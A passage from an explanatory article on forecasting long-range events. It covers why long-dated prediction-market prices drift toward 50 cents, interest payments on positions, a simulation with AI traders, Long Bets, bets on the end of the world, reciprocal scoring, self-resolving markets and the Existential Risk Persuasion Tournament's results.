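The ranges for 5% and 95% extend much further toward 50 cents than away from it. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, traced this to the different amounts of money the two sides must risk. Suppose a contract is worth 20 cents and resolves in a year. If the price falls to 18 cents, a buyer risks 18 cents to gain 2 on average, a return of 11%. If it rises to 22 cents, someone betting against the event risks 78 cents to gain the same 2 cents, a return of 2.6%. With bonds at 4%, traders will correct the first error and ignore the second, so unlikely events tend to be overpriced. Likely events tend to be underpriced because Yes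 is then the more expensive side.

Page and Clemen reached the same result by considering which traders leave the market. When the price is high, buyers have to commit more money than sellers, so as the wait gets longer, more buyers drop out and the price falls toward 50 cents. This holds if traders' beliefs cluster around a central value, but not necessarily for every spread of opinion.

A long wait can also stop trading altogether. Two people can find a price they would both accept only if their beliefs differ by more than *b* − 1, which is 48 percentage points over ten years at 4% interest. Ana and Ben, at 80% and 50%, are 30 points apart. They could trade on a tram line due to open within about six and a half years, but on a later one their combined lost interest would exceed their combined expected winnings.

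These ranges apply if traders hold their contracts to the end. Ana can buy today and sell next year if the price has risen, which shortens the wait. But she is then betting that other traders will come to agree with her, which may take years.

### How large is the bias?

Page and Clemen tested their theory on Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed, using 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. Prices were reasonably well calibrated in the last 100 days before a market expired and more biased before that.

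The theory doesn't account for everything Page and Clemen found. Political contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 10.9% of the time, while contracts on other subjects were only slightly miscalibrated. Yet the political and sports markets lasted about equally long on average (257 and 236 days), so traders in both gave up similar amounts of interest. Something else must have distorted the political prices, and they could only suggest manipulation. People also bought contracts above 95 cents with a year or more to run, although a savings account at 5% would have paid more. Perhaps these buyers enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what others inferred from the price.

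Prices far ahead of an event can also be inaccurate because little information exists yet. Like the forecaster who gives every basketball team a 50% chance, traders with little information can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. This problem is separate from opportunity cost, which harms calibration. Page and Clemen accept that more information might also improve calibration, which their data can't rule out.

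Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, came closer to separating the two causes by studying Polymarket contracts whose outcomes traders considered almost certain. For months, a contract against the return of Jesus Christ in 2025 traded at about 96 cents. Someone who bought it a year ahead would have earned 4.2%, roughly the interest on a safe bond. Someone who read the other side's 4-cent price as a probability would have concluded that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

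For each length of time before payment, Gebele and Matthes took the highest prices at which such contracts traded, assuming that traders had almost no doubt about those outcomes. From these prices they calculated the yearly return that traders demanded for waiting, which averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how many of the highest prices they used. They then corrected all the prices for this return.

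Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced by an extra 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days left to run. Correcting for the cost of waiting reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.9 points, so that cost explained 48–88% of the pattern.

The same correction barely improved overall accuracy. The average Brier score in the sample was 0.032 in the last 30 days and 0.107 more than 180 days ahead. Correcting the long-range prices reduced their calibration error by 20% but improved their Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Nearly all the loss of accuracy at long range therefore had other causes, most likely that traders couldn't yet know the answer.

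The 48–88% estimate may be too high, because Gebele and Matthes left out markets in which a high price later collapsed. Leaving them out makes the remaining high prices look too low. Prices in longer contracts have more time to collapse, so the omission could produce some of the pattern that Gebele and Matthes attribute to waiting. They acknowledge that if even the highest prices reflected some doubt about the outcome, the return for waiting would look larger than it was.

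### Paying interest on open positions

Exchanges can compensate traders for tying up money by paying interest on it. In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. The rate is variable, and by early December 2026 it was 3.50% for US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a 4% reward, which it says is meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate." As of March 2026, Polymarket paid the reward on only 13 events, none later than the 2028 US elections.

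Paying interest on contracts narrows the range of prices that traders leave uncorrected. Suppose bonds pay 4% and the trader who believes the chance is 5% must wait ten years. If her contracts earn no interest, she won't trade at prices from about 3.4 to 36 cents. If they earn 3.5%, that range shrinks to about 4.7 to 11 cents, assuming that the price stays level and she keeps the interest in her account. But if she would otherwise buy shares and expects them to return 7% a year, the range is still about 3 to 39 cents, even with the interest. Antweiler therefore proposed that the exchange invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, with returns suited to each person's attitude to risk.

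An exchange normally pays interest on a position's current value, which may be less than the trader paid. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its prices still showed the long-range bias. Page and Clemen suggest that the threshold excluded too many people, or that good traders had better uses for their money. A trader who gains 2% per trade makes about 10% from five trades in a row, so a bank's rate of interest wouldn't persuade her to lock up her money for a year.

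### A simulation with AI traders

Few markets have paid interest for years and then resolved, so Maresca tested the policy on simulated ones. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each trader started with $10,000. The true probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader got 200 random draws as a private clue to it. They traded for ten rounds, then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one.

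Half of Maresca's markets resolved in four days, when the other investments, a safe asset and a risky one, would have earned almost nothing. The rest resolved in two years, when the safe asset would have earned 8% and the risky one 20% on average. Within each half, some markets paid interest on contracts and some didn't. Maresca ran 100 markets of each type.

| Market | Average error of the last price | Share of wealth in contracts |
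|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Antweiler's theory, adapted to these conditions, had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. Maresca also cites biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points from the Intrade study, but that comparison looks mistaken. In Page and Clemen's article, 4.7 points is the bias at 20 cents for all horizons combined, and 10.9% is the share of political contracts at that price that paid out.

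Paying interest affected participation much more than accuracy. Traders had 17% of their wealth in two-year contracts without interest and 62% with it. The accuracy results depended on which prices Maresca used. With midpoints instead of last trade prices, neither the harm from the longer wait nor the benefit of interest was statistically significant in the final round.

More participation doesn't guarantee better prices. On Intrade, neither trade size nor a market's total volume significantly affected calibration. Maresca suggests that busier markets would be harder to manipulate, but the simulation included no manipulators.

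Simulated traders can show whether the theory works when everyone understands it and wants only to finish with as much money as possible, but not how strongly people would react, because nobody in the simulation really waited two years. A human trader may need the money for a house, get bored, or worry that the exchange will fail. Maresca also dropped cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely bought contracts. Real markets include such people, so the 62% figure probably overstates how much money interest would attract. The ten traders were also copies of one model, and many questions about climate or technology take much longer than two years to resolve.

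Data from real exchanges are still thin. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons, as expected if paying interest helps. The two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gebele and Matthes saw no clear change after Polymarket introduced its reward, and they describe how it could backfire. Anyone who holds both Yes and No in an eligible market earns 4% whatever the outcome, and may then demand at least that much from contracts in markets without the reward.

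### Releasing money early

Polymarket has another remedy for some questions with several possible winners. Suppose three candidates are running, and a trader holds No contracts on the first two. Only one candidate can win, so at least one of her contracts must pay $1. Polymarket lets her exchange the pair for $1 now and a Yes contract on the third candidate, which together are worth the same as the pair whoever wins.

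The saving grows with the number of candidates. If eight are running and seven are hopeless, someone who holds No on all seven can get $6 back at once and wait only for the last dollar. According to Gebele and Matthes's formula, if the wait would normally hold a No contract down to 96 cents, this exchange raises it to 99.4 cents. Prices on Polymarket fit the theory, since contracts that could be exchanged this way traded closer to $1 than ordinary ones, and closer still when there were more candidates. But the method doesn't work for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a tram line will open by 2036.

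### Long Bets

People who bet with each other can avoid the cost of waiting by investing the pot. Suppose Ana stakes $65 and Ben $35 on an event ten years away, and Cara keeps the $100 in a drawer. The stakes could have earned $48 at 4% a year, but the two bettors' expected gains add up to only $30, so both would do better to invest the money themselves. If Cara instead puts the $100 in bonds at the same rate and the winner takes everything, they lose no interest by waiting. The pot grows to $148, and each person's expected gain rises in proportion, from $15 to $22.

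Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, does something similar for charity. Under the terms described in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (Kaufman, 2019), both sides stake the same amount, at least $200 each, and the foundation invests the money. The winner names a charity, which gets both stakes and half the investment income. The foundation keeps the other half.

Kaufman compared a ten-year bet with a donor-advised fund, an account that invests money its owner has already committed to charity. If investments return 7% a year, $1,000 in such a fund becomes $1,967 after ten years. Someone certain to win a ten-year bet with $1,000 on each side could direct $2,967, about 50% more.

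If she isn't, the fee gradually makes the bet worse than the fund. Suppose each dollar invested grows to *g* dollars, and she is confident of winning with probability *c*. The bet gives her charity 1 + *g* dollars per dollar staked if she wins, so its average value is *c*(1 + *g*), while the fund gives *g* for certain. The two are equal when

*c* = *g*/(1 + *g*).

At 7% a year, someone who is 60% confident breaks even at 6 years, someone 75% confident at 16 years, and someone 90% confident at 32 years. Beyond those points, the charity does better without the bet. If the foundation passed on all the income, the winner's charity would get 2*g*, and the break-even confidence would be 50% at any horizon. The penalty on long bets therefore comes entirely from the fee, even though the project is meant to encourage such bets.

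The calculation gives a lost bet no value, although the opponent's charity may do good work too. The programmer who wrote the site's original software replied to Kaufman that hardly anyone makes a Long Bet to raise as much money as possible. He thought bettors wanted a clear public test and probably regarded the fee as a donation. The foundation also keeps a record of the bet and arranges a verdict, which an ordinary charitable fund wouldn't do.

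The site's most famous bet supports him. In 2008 Warren Buffett bet Protégé Partners, an investment firm, that an index fund of large US companies would do better over ten years than five funds that invest in hedge funds. The index fund gained about 126% and the best of the five about 88%, so Buffett won. Each side had paid roughly $318,000 for bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end. In 2012 they moved the money into shares of Buffett's company, and the winning charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received about $2.2 million instead of the planned $1 million.

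In another early bet, the blogger Dave Winer beat Martin Nisenholtz, a New York Times executive, by predicting in 2002 that blogs would rank above the newspaper in Google searches for the top news stories of 2007. Such wins for the predictor seem unusual. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on Kaufman's post, found that false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one among the expired predictions on Long Bets. The site allows only even odds, so a skeptic who could have bet against all of them would have made a good profit.

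### Inflation, default and death

Inflation reduces the value of any pot that earns nothing. After twenty years of 3% inflation, $100 buys what $55 buys today. Simon and Ehrlich avoided part of this problem by adjusting the metal prices for inflation. Investing the pot also helps, but the investment's value shouldn't depend on the event being bet on. If Ana bets on a long economic slump and the pot is in shares, she will win it when the shares are worth little.

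Bettors can avoid tying up money by promising to pay later. Both can then invest their stakes however they like, but they have to trust each other for years. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 3% chance each year that Ben will go broke, disappear or change his mind about paying. The chance that he will still pay after ten years is then 74%. If Ana is certain to pay when she loses, her expected gain on the $65 and $35 bet falls from $15 to less than $8 after ten years and about $2 after twenty. Bettors therefore have to choose between the cost of locking money away and the risk of not being paid, both of which grow with time.

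Traders on an exchange can miss out on interest and also risk losing their money if the exchange closes. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* reports that some people feared Intrade or its larger rival Betfair would close while holding their money. Intrade did stop trading in 2013, after finding financial irregularities. A 1% yearly risk of losing everything costs a trader about as much as giving up another percentage point of interest, so 3.5% interest from an exchange may be worth less than the same rate from a government.

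The bettors may also die. Long Bets has one bet that runs from 2002 to 2150, and the foundation holds the money and will pay the winner's charity. Two friends need to write down whether their estates will pay or whether a death cancels the bet. If the bet is about something that could kill them, such as a pandemic, canceling puts the person who predicted the danger at a disadvantage, because she loses her winnings in the cases where she was most right.

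### Betting on the end of the world

In the extreme case, one side can never collect. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity will die out within ten years, and Ben thinks the chance is 1%. If they make an ordinary bet and humanity dies out, nobody will be left to pay or collect. If humanity survives, Ana has to pay Ben. She can only lose, however good the odds, so an onlooker could learn nothing about her beliefs from her refusal to bet. One of Kaufman's readers made the same point about a bet that a particle collider would destroy the world.

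A prediction market has the same problem. A contract that pays $1 after everyone is dead is worthless today, even to someone who is certain it will pay, so pessimists have no reason to buy it and push up the price. The price doesn't have to fall to zero either, because optimists tie up nearly a dollar for every contract they bet against. If they could earn 4% interest elsewhere for ten years, nobody would bet against extinction at a price below 32 cents, even if they were sure it wouldn't happen. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents even if nobody believed the chance of extinction was 10%.

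A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays first. In 2017, Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky and paid him $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime, and he owes nothing if he is right.

In financial terms this is a loan. Doubling $100 in thirteen years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. To see what the odds imply, let *d* be the probability that the world ends first and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that each man could get elsewhere. The bet is even when

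200(1 − *d*) = 100(1 + *r*)¹³.

The break-even probability is 50% if *r* is zero, 35% if *r* is 2%, and only 6% if *r* is 5%. Caplan gains on average if *d* is below that figure, and Yudkowsky gains if it is above. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read the terms as even odds on the end of the world, because someone in Yudkowsky's position who could invest the $100 at 5% after inflation would have accepted them with a fairly low estimate of the danger.

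By the same formula, if Ana and Ben can both earn 2% after inflation and Ben pays Ana $100 today, they both expect to gain from any repayment between $123 and $152 in ten years, in today's money. A repayment closer to $123 favors Ana.

Prepayment works only if the pessimist has a good use for money now. If Ana leaves Ben's $100 in the bank, it will be as useless to her as any other winnings when the world ends. She has to spend it before then on something she values, such as a holiday or research into preventing the disaster. She could also borrow the money from a bank, so she has no financial reason to deal with Ben unless he offers better terms.

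Ben takes the larger risk of default. He pays Ana first, and no judge holds her stake. She thinks she may never have to repay him, and she has good reason to spend the money. If he asked her to set aside $150 as security, he would be protected, but she would have less to spend than before the bet. People can rely on reputation when such a bet is for $100, but for $100,000 Ben would want security, and Ana would lose the benefit of being paid in advance.

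## Can tournaments handle questions that resolve decades from now?

A tournament doesn't tie up anyone's money, so Ana can give an event a 1% chance of happening by 2100 without losing 74 years of interest. But she has little reason to think hard about her forecast. At 4% interest, a $1,000 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $55 today, and she probably won't live to collect it or learn from the result. People improve at forecasting partly by seeing how their forecasts turn out, and someone who waits ten years for each result gets only four or five chances in a career.

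Even a proper scoring rule fails for questions about human extinction, because a forecaster who cares only about collecting the prize should say 0%, whatever she believes.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good short-run stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have tried to get around these problems by scoring people's forecasts against those of other forecasters, or against events that will happen soon.

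### Predicting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that this gives people a reason to look for the truth. If Ana expects the other group to research a question carefully, her best way to predict their answer is to do the same research. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

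Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may settle on an answer that takes less work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, so the lazy answers are as stable as the careful one. Karger and colleagues, who devised this example, show that the careful answer is the only stable one if at least one person will always do the work, the others know this, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number.

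People in a long-running dispute don't expect that. Suppose Ana thinks a disaster has a 20% chance but expects the other group's median to be 6%. If the organizer subtracts the squared gap from her prize, she does best by saying 6%. She may also care about being right. If she gives weight α to the truth and π to the prize, her best forecast is

(α × 20% + π × 6%)/(α + π),

which is 13% when the weights are equal. Karger and colleagues' model avoids this distortion by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so that each person expects the others to agree with her on average.

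Ana also has a reason to ignore evidence that the other group probably won't find. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for June 30. One group competed for prizes based on what happened, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

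| Group | Error of best guess | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on what happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who had to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people scored on the outcome, though slightly less accurate when the researchers counted the full range. Both groups clearly beat people with no reason to be accurate.

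This is encouraging, but the test was easier than forecasting decades ahead. The superforecasters knew the researchers would score them on what happened on June 30, so the people trying to match them also had a reason to predict the outcome. On a question about 2100, neither group would expect to be scored on the outcome. The test questions also resolved in less than four weeks.

In a second study, run in August 2020 without such a panel, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths with no change in policy were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and the count had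 reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams that read the same epidemiological models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, typically by about 15%.

### Letting a later trader settle the market

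*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders based on a later trader's forecast instead of the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast determines what nearly all the other traders earn.

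The payments work like those of an LMSR market, except that a contract pays the last forecast instead of $1 or nothing. If the last person says *r*, someone who moved the price from *p* to *q* gains

*b*(*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))).

Suppose *b* is $100 and Ana moves the price from 50% to 80%. She gains $19 if the last person also says 80% and $5 if he says 70%, but loses $22 if he says 50%.

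Ana could try to influence him. If she said 90% and he believed her, she would gain $37, because confident agreement pays more than doubtful agreement. The organizer therefore needs many people with their own evidence to come after her, so that her forecast has little effect on the last person's. The organizer pays the last *k* people a flat fee instead of scoring them, so everyone who is scored has at least *k* people after them.

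Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the last person's expected forecast can differ from Ana's own belief by at most

¼((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η))(1 − δ)^*k*,

where η is the lowest probability of anyone's receiving any particular piece of evidence, and δ measures how informative the evidence is. If each person has one clue that points the right way 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and δ is about 0.083. Keeping the difference below one percentage point then takes 45 later forecasters. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

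Honesty is then each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but the proof also requires everyone to reason correctly, care only about average gains and start with the same beliefs. Their evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed, and no one's evidence can be almost worthless or almost conclusive. Everyone must also know that all the others meet these conditions.

Ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions as self-resolving markets to guarantee honesty. But when those assumptions fail, an ordinary market still pays whoever was right about the outcome, while a self-resolving market can pay everyone who makes the same mistake.

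People could also all repeat the opening price. They would earn nothing because nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast, so repeating it is less attractive than forecasting honestly. Under reciprocal scoring, by contrast, people who agree on a lazy answer can win the full prize.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares such a market to a bubble, because its contracts are worth only what later traders say they are. One market on scientific replications paid traders according to its final prices, because the replications took too long, and it correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected the actual results to determine their pay, so they had the usual reasons to be honest. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tried their design on real traders, and they call such tests the most important next step.

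### Early warning signs

An organizer can also score people on a proxy question and work out what its answer implies about the distant event. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of a certain disaster by 2100. She also thinks a particular warning sign has a 40% chance of appearing before 2030 if the disaster is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability of seeing the sign is

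0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 22%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance, and a warning sign has a 40% chance of appearing if the disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, her probability of disaster rises to 0.04/0.22, or 18%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 0.06/0.78, or 7.7%. The sign is twice as likely if the disaster is coming, so seeing it doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise her forecast to 31%. If the second sign tends to appear whenever the first does, she should raise her forecast by less.

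In 2030 the organizer can score Ana's 22% forecast for the warning sign, which gives her a reason to study the sign now. But nobody can yet score her belief that the sign is twice as likely before a disaster as otherwise. Suppose Ben also gives the disaster a 10% chance and the sign a 22% chance, but thinks the two are unrelated. If the sign appears, he and Ana will get the same score, but she will raise her estimate of the disaster's chance to 18% while he stays at 10%.

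The sign can help predict the disaster without causing it, but a forecast about a policy needs to capture what the policy itself would change. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a national mask mandate, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues therefore told forecasters to imagine that the government imposed each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

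In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a method called conditional trees for finding informative signs, using AI risk as the test case. AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to test thousands of possible signs. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best ones now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Alexander lists as an open problem whether they are equally good at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

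### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried several of these ideas in its 2022 tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats, with dates from 2024 to 2100. The organizers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

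The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives each group's median forecasts for 2100 and defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who worried more about one threat tended to worry more about the others, which suggests that general outlook had some effect on their forecasts.

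Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by their score. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. This fits the explanation, but they may also have thought the danger was many years away. They also overestimated how worried other people were, which is stronger evidence because the researchers could check it.

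Participants also blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. That participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

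The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the gap between the groups may partly be due to who agreed to take part.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives anyone with views near the middle an advantage at this task, whether or not those views are correct. So the result may not mean that the lower estimates are more reliable.

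In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants much less, since they had more experience with probabilities or with the subject, but the tournament didn't test this.

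### The first results

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Other AI results besides the Olympiad also surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three tests of language models.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
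| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these three questions and the Olympiad question were unrelated, the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models affected all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

The superforecasters did better on clean energy, though both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tons a year and experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

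Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' combined median was much more accurate than a typical individual, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Such rules suit questions about things that change slowly or events that are unlikely to happen, as many of these were, but they would not have predicted a sudden break.

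### Does short-run skill last?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, such as how far bond yields would move in a crisis. Nobody has comparable evidence of accuracy on twenty-year questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy showed no link to their views on long-run risk, so organizers can't simply ask the best short-run forecasters who is right about 2100.

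Some of the longest-running data comes from Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 collected forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts looked further ahead. This suggests that expertise can help over decades, but not on every subject. Both topics were chosen because they change slowly, so the results may not apply to fast-moving technology.

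Metaculus can't yet show how accurate forecasts are over decades. It has existed only since the 2010s, and its long-range questions that have already resolved are a misleading sample. Suppose it had listed 100 events in 2020, each with a 20% chance of happening by 2040. If six have happened by now, those questions have resolved Yes and the other 94 are still open. Someone who scored only the resolved questions would find that events given a 20% chance happened every time, even though every forecast was right.

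Forecasts about AI provide more evidence, mostly from predictions looking one to six years ahead. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when machines would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers and found that, as a whole, they were "just right".

An AI Digest survey collected 421 forecasts of AI progress in 2025, mostly from people who had not worked in AI for long and who rated its dangers as high. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

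Half of the forecasters expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected it later, so a year of results didn't help show which group was right about the longer term.

The revenue forecasts show how a modest error can grow. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. A forecast that revenue will triple is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, and would be too low by a factor of 10 after five years if both growth rates continued.

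Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself also underestimated progress, expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

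*2025 in AI predictions* seems to contradict this, since it found that most of the public predictions it checked had overestimated AI. But it collected notable statements, which people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make. Surveys that ask everyone the same questions avoid this selection bias, so they are better evidence of what forecasters in general expected.

Longer forecasts also seem to have done better on technology than on its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical predictions largely held up, including the progression from chatbots to AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo suggests that forecasters could extend steady trends in computing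 but have no similar method for politics. This is only one scenario, and many others made in 2021 have been forgotten, but the result fits the AI Digest survey, where people predicted benchmarks better than revenue and public opinion.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think better forecasts of catastrophic risks could save enough lives to justify the effort, even if useful forecasting reaches only one to five years ahead. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have confirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. In 2030, the researchers can check whether the people who were most accurate about 2024 were also most accurate about 2030, and they plan to repeat the comparison in 2050.
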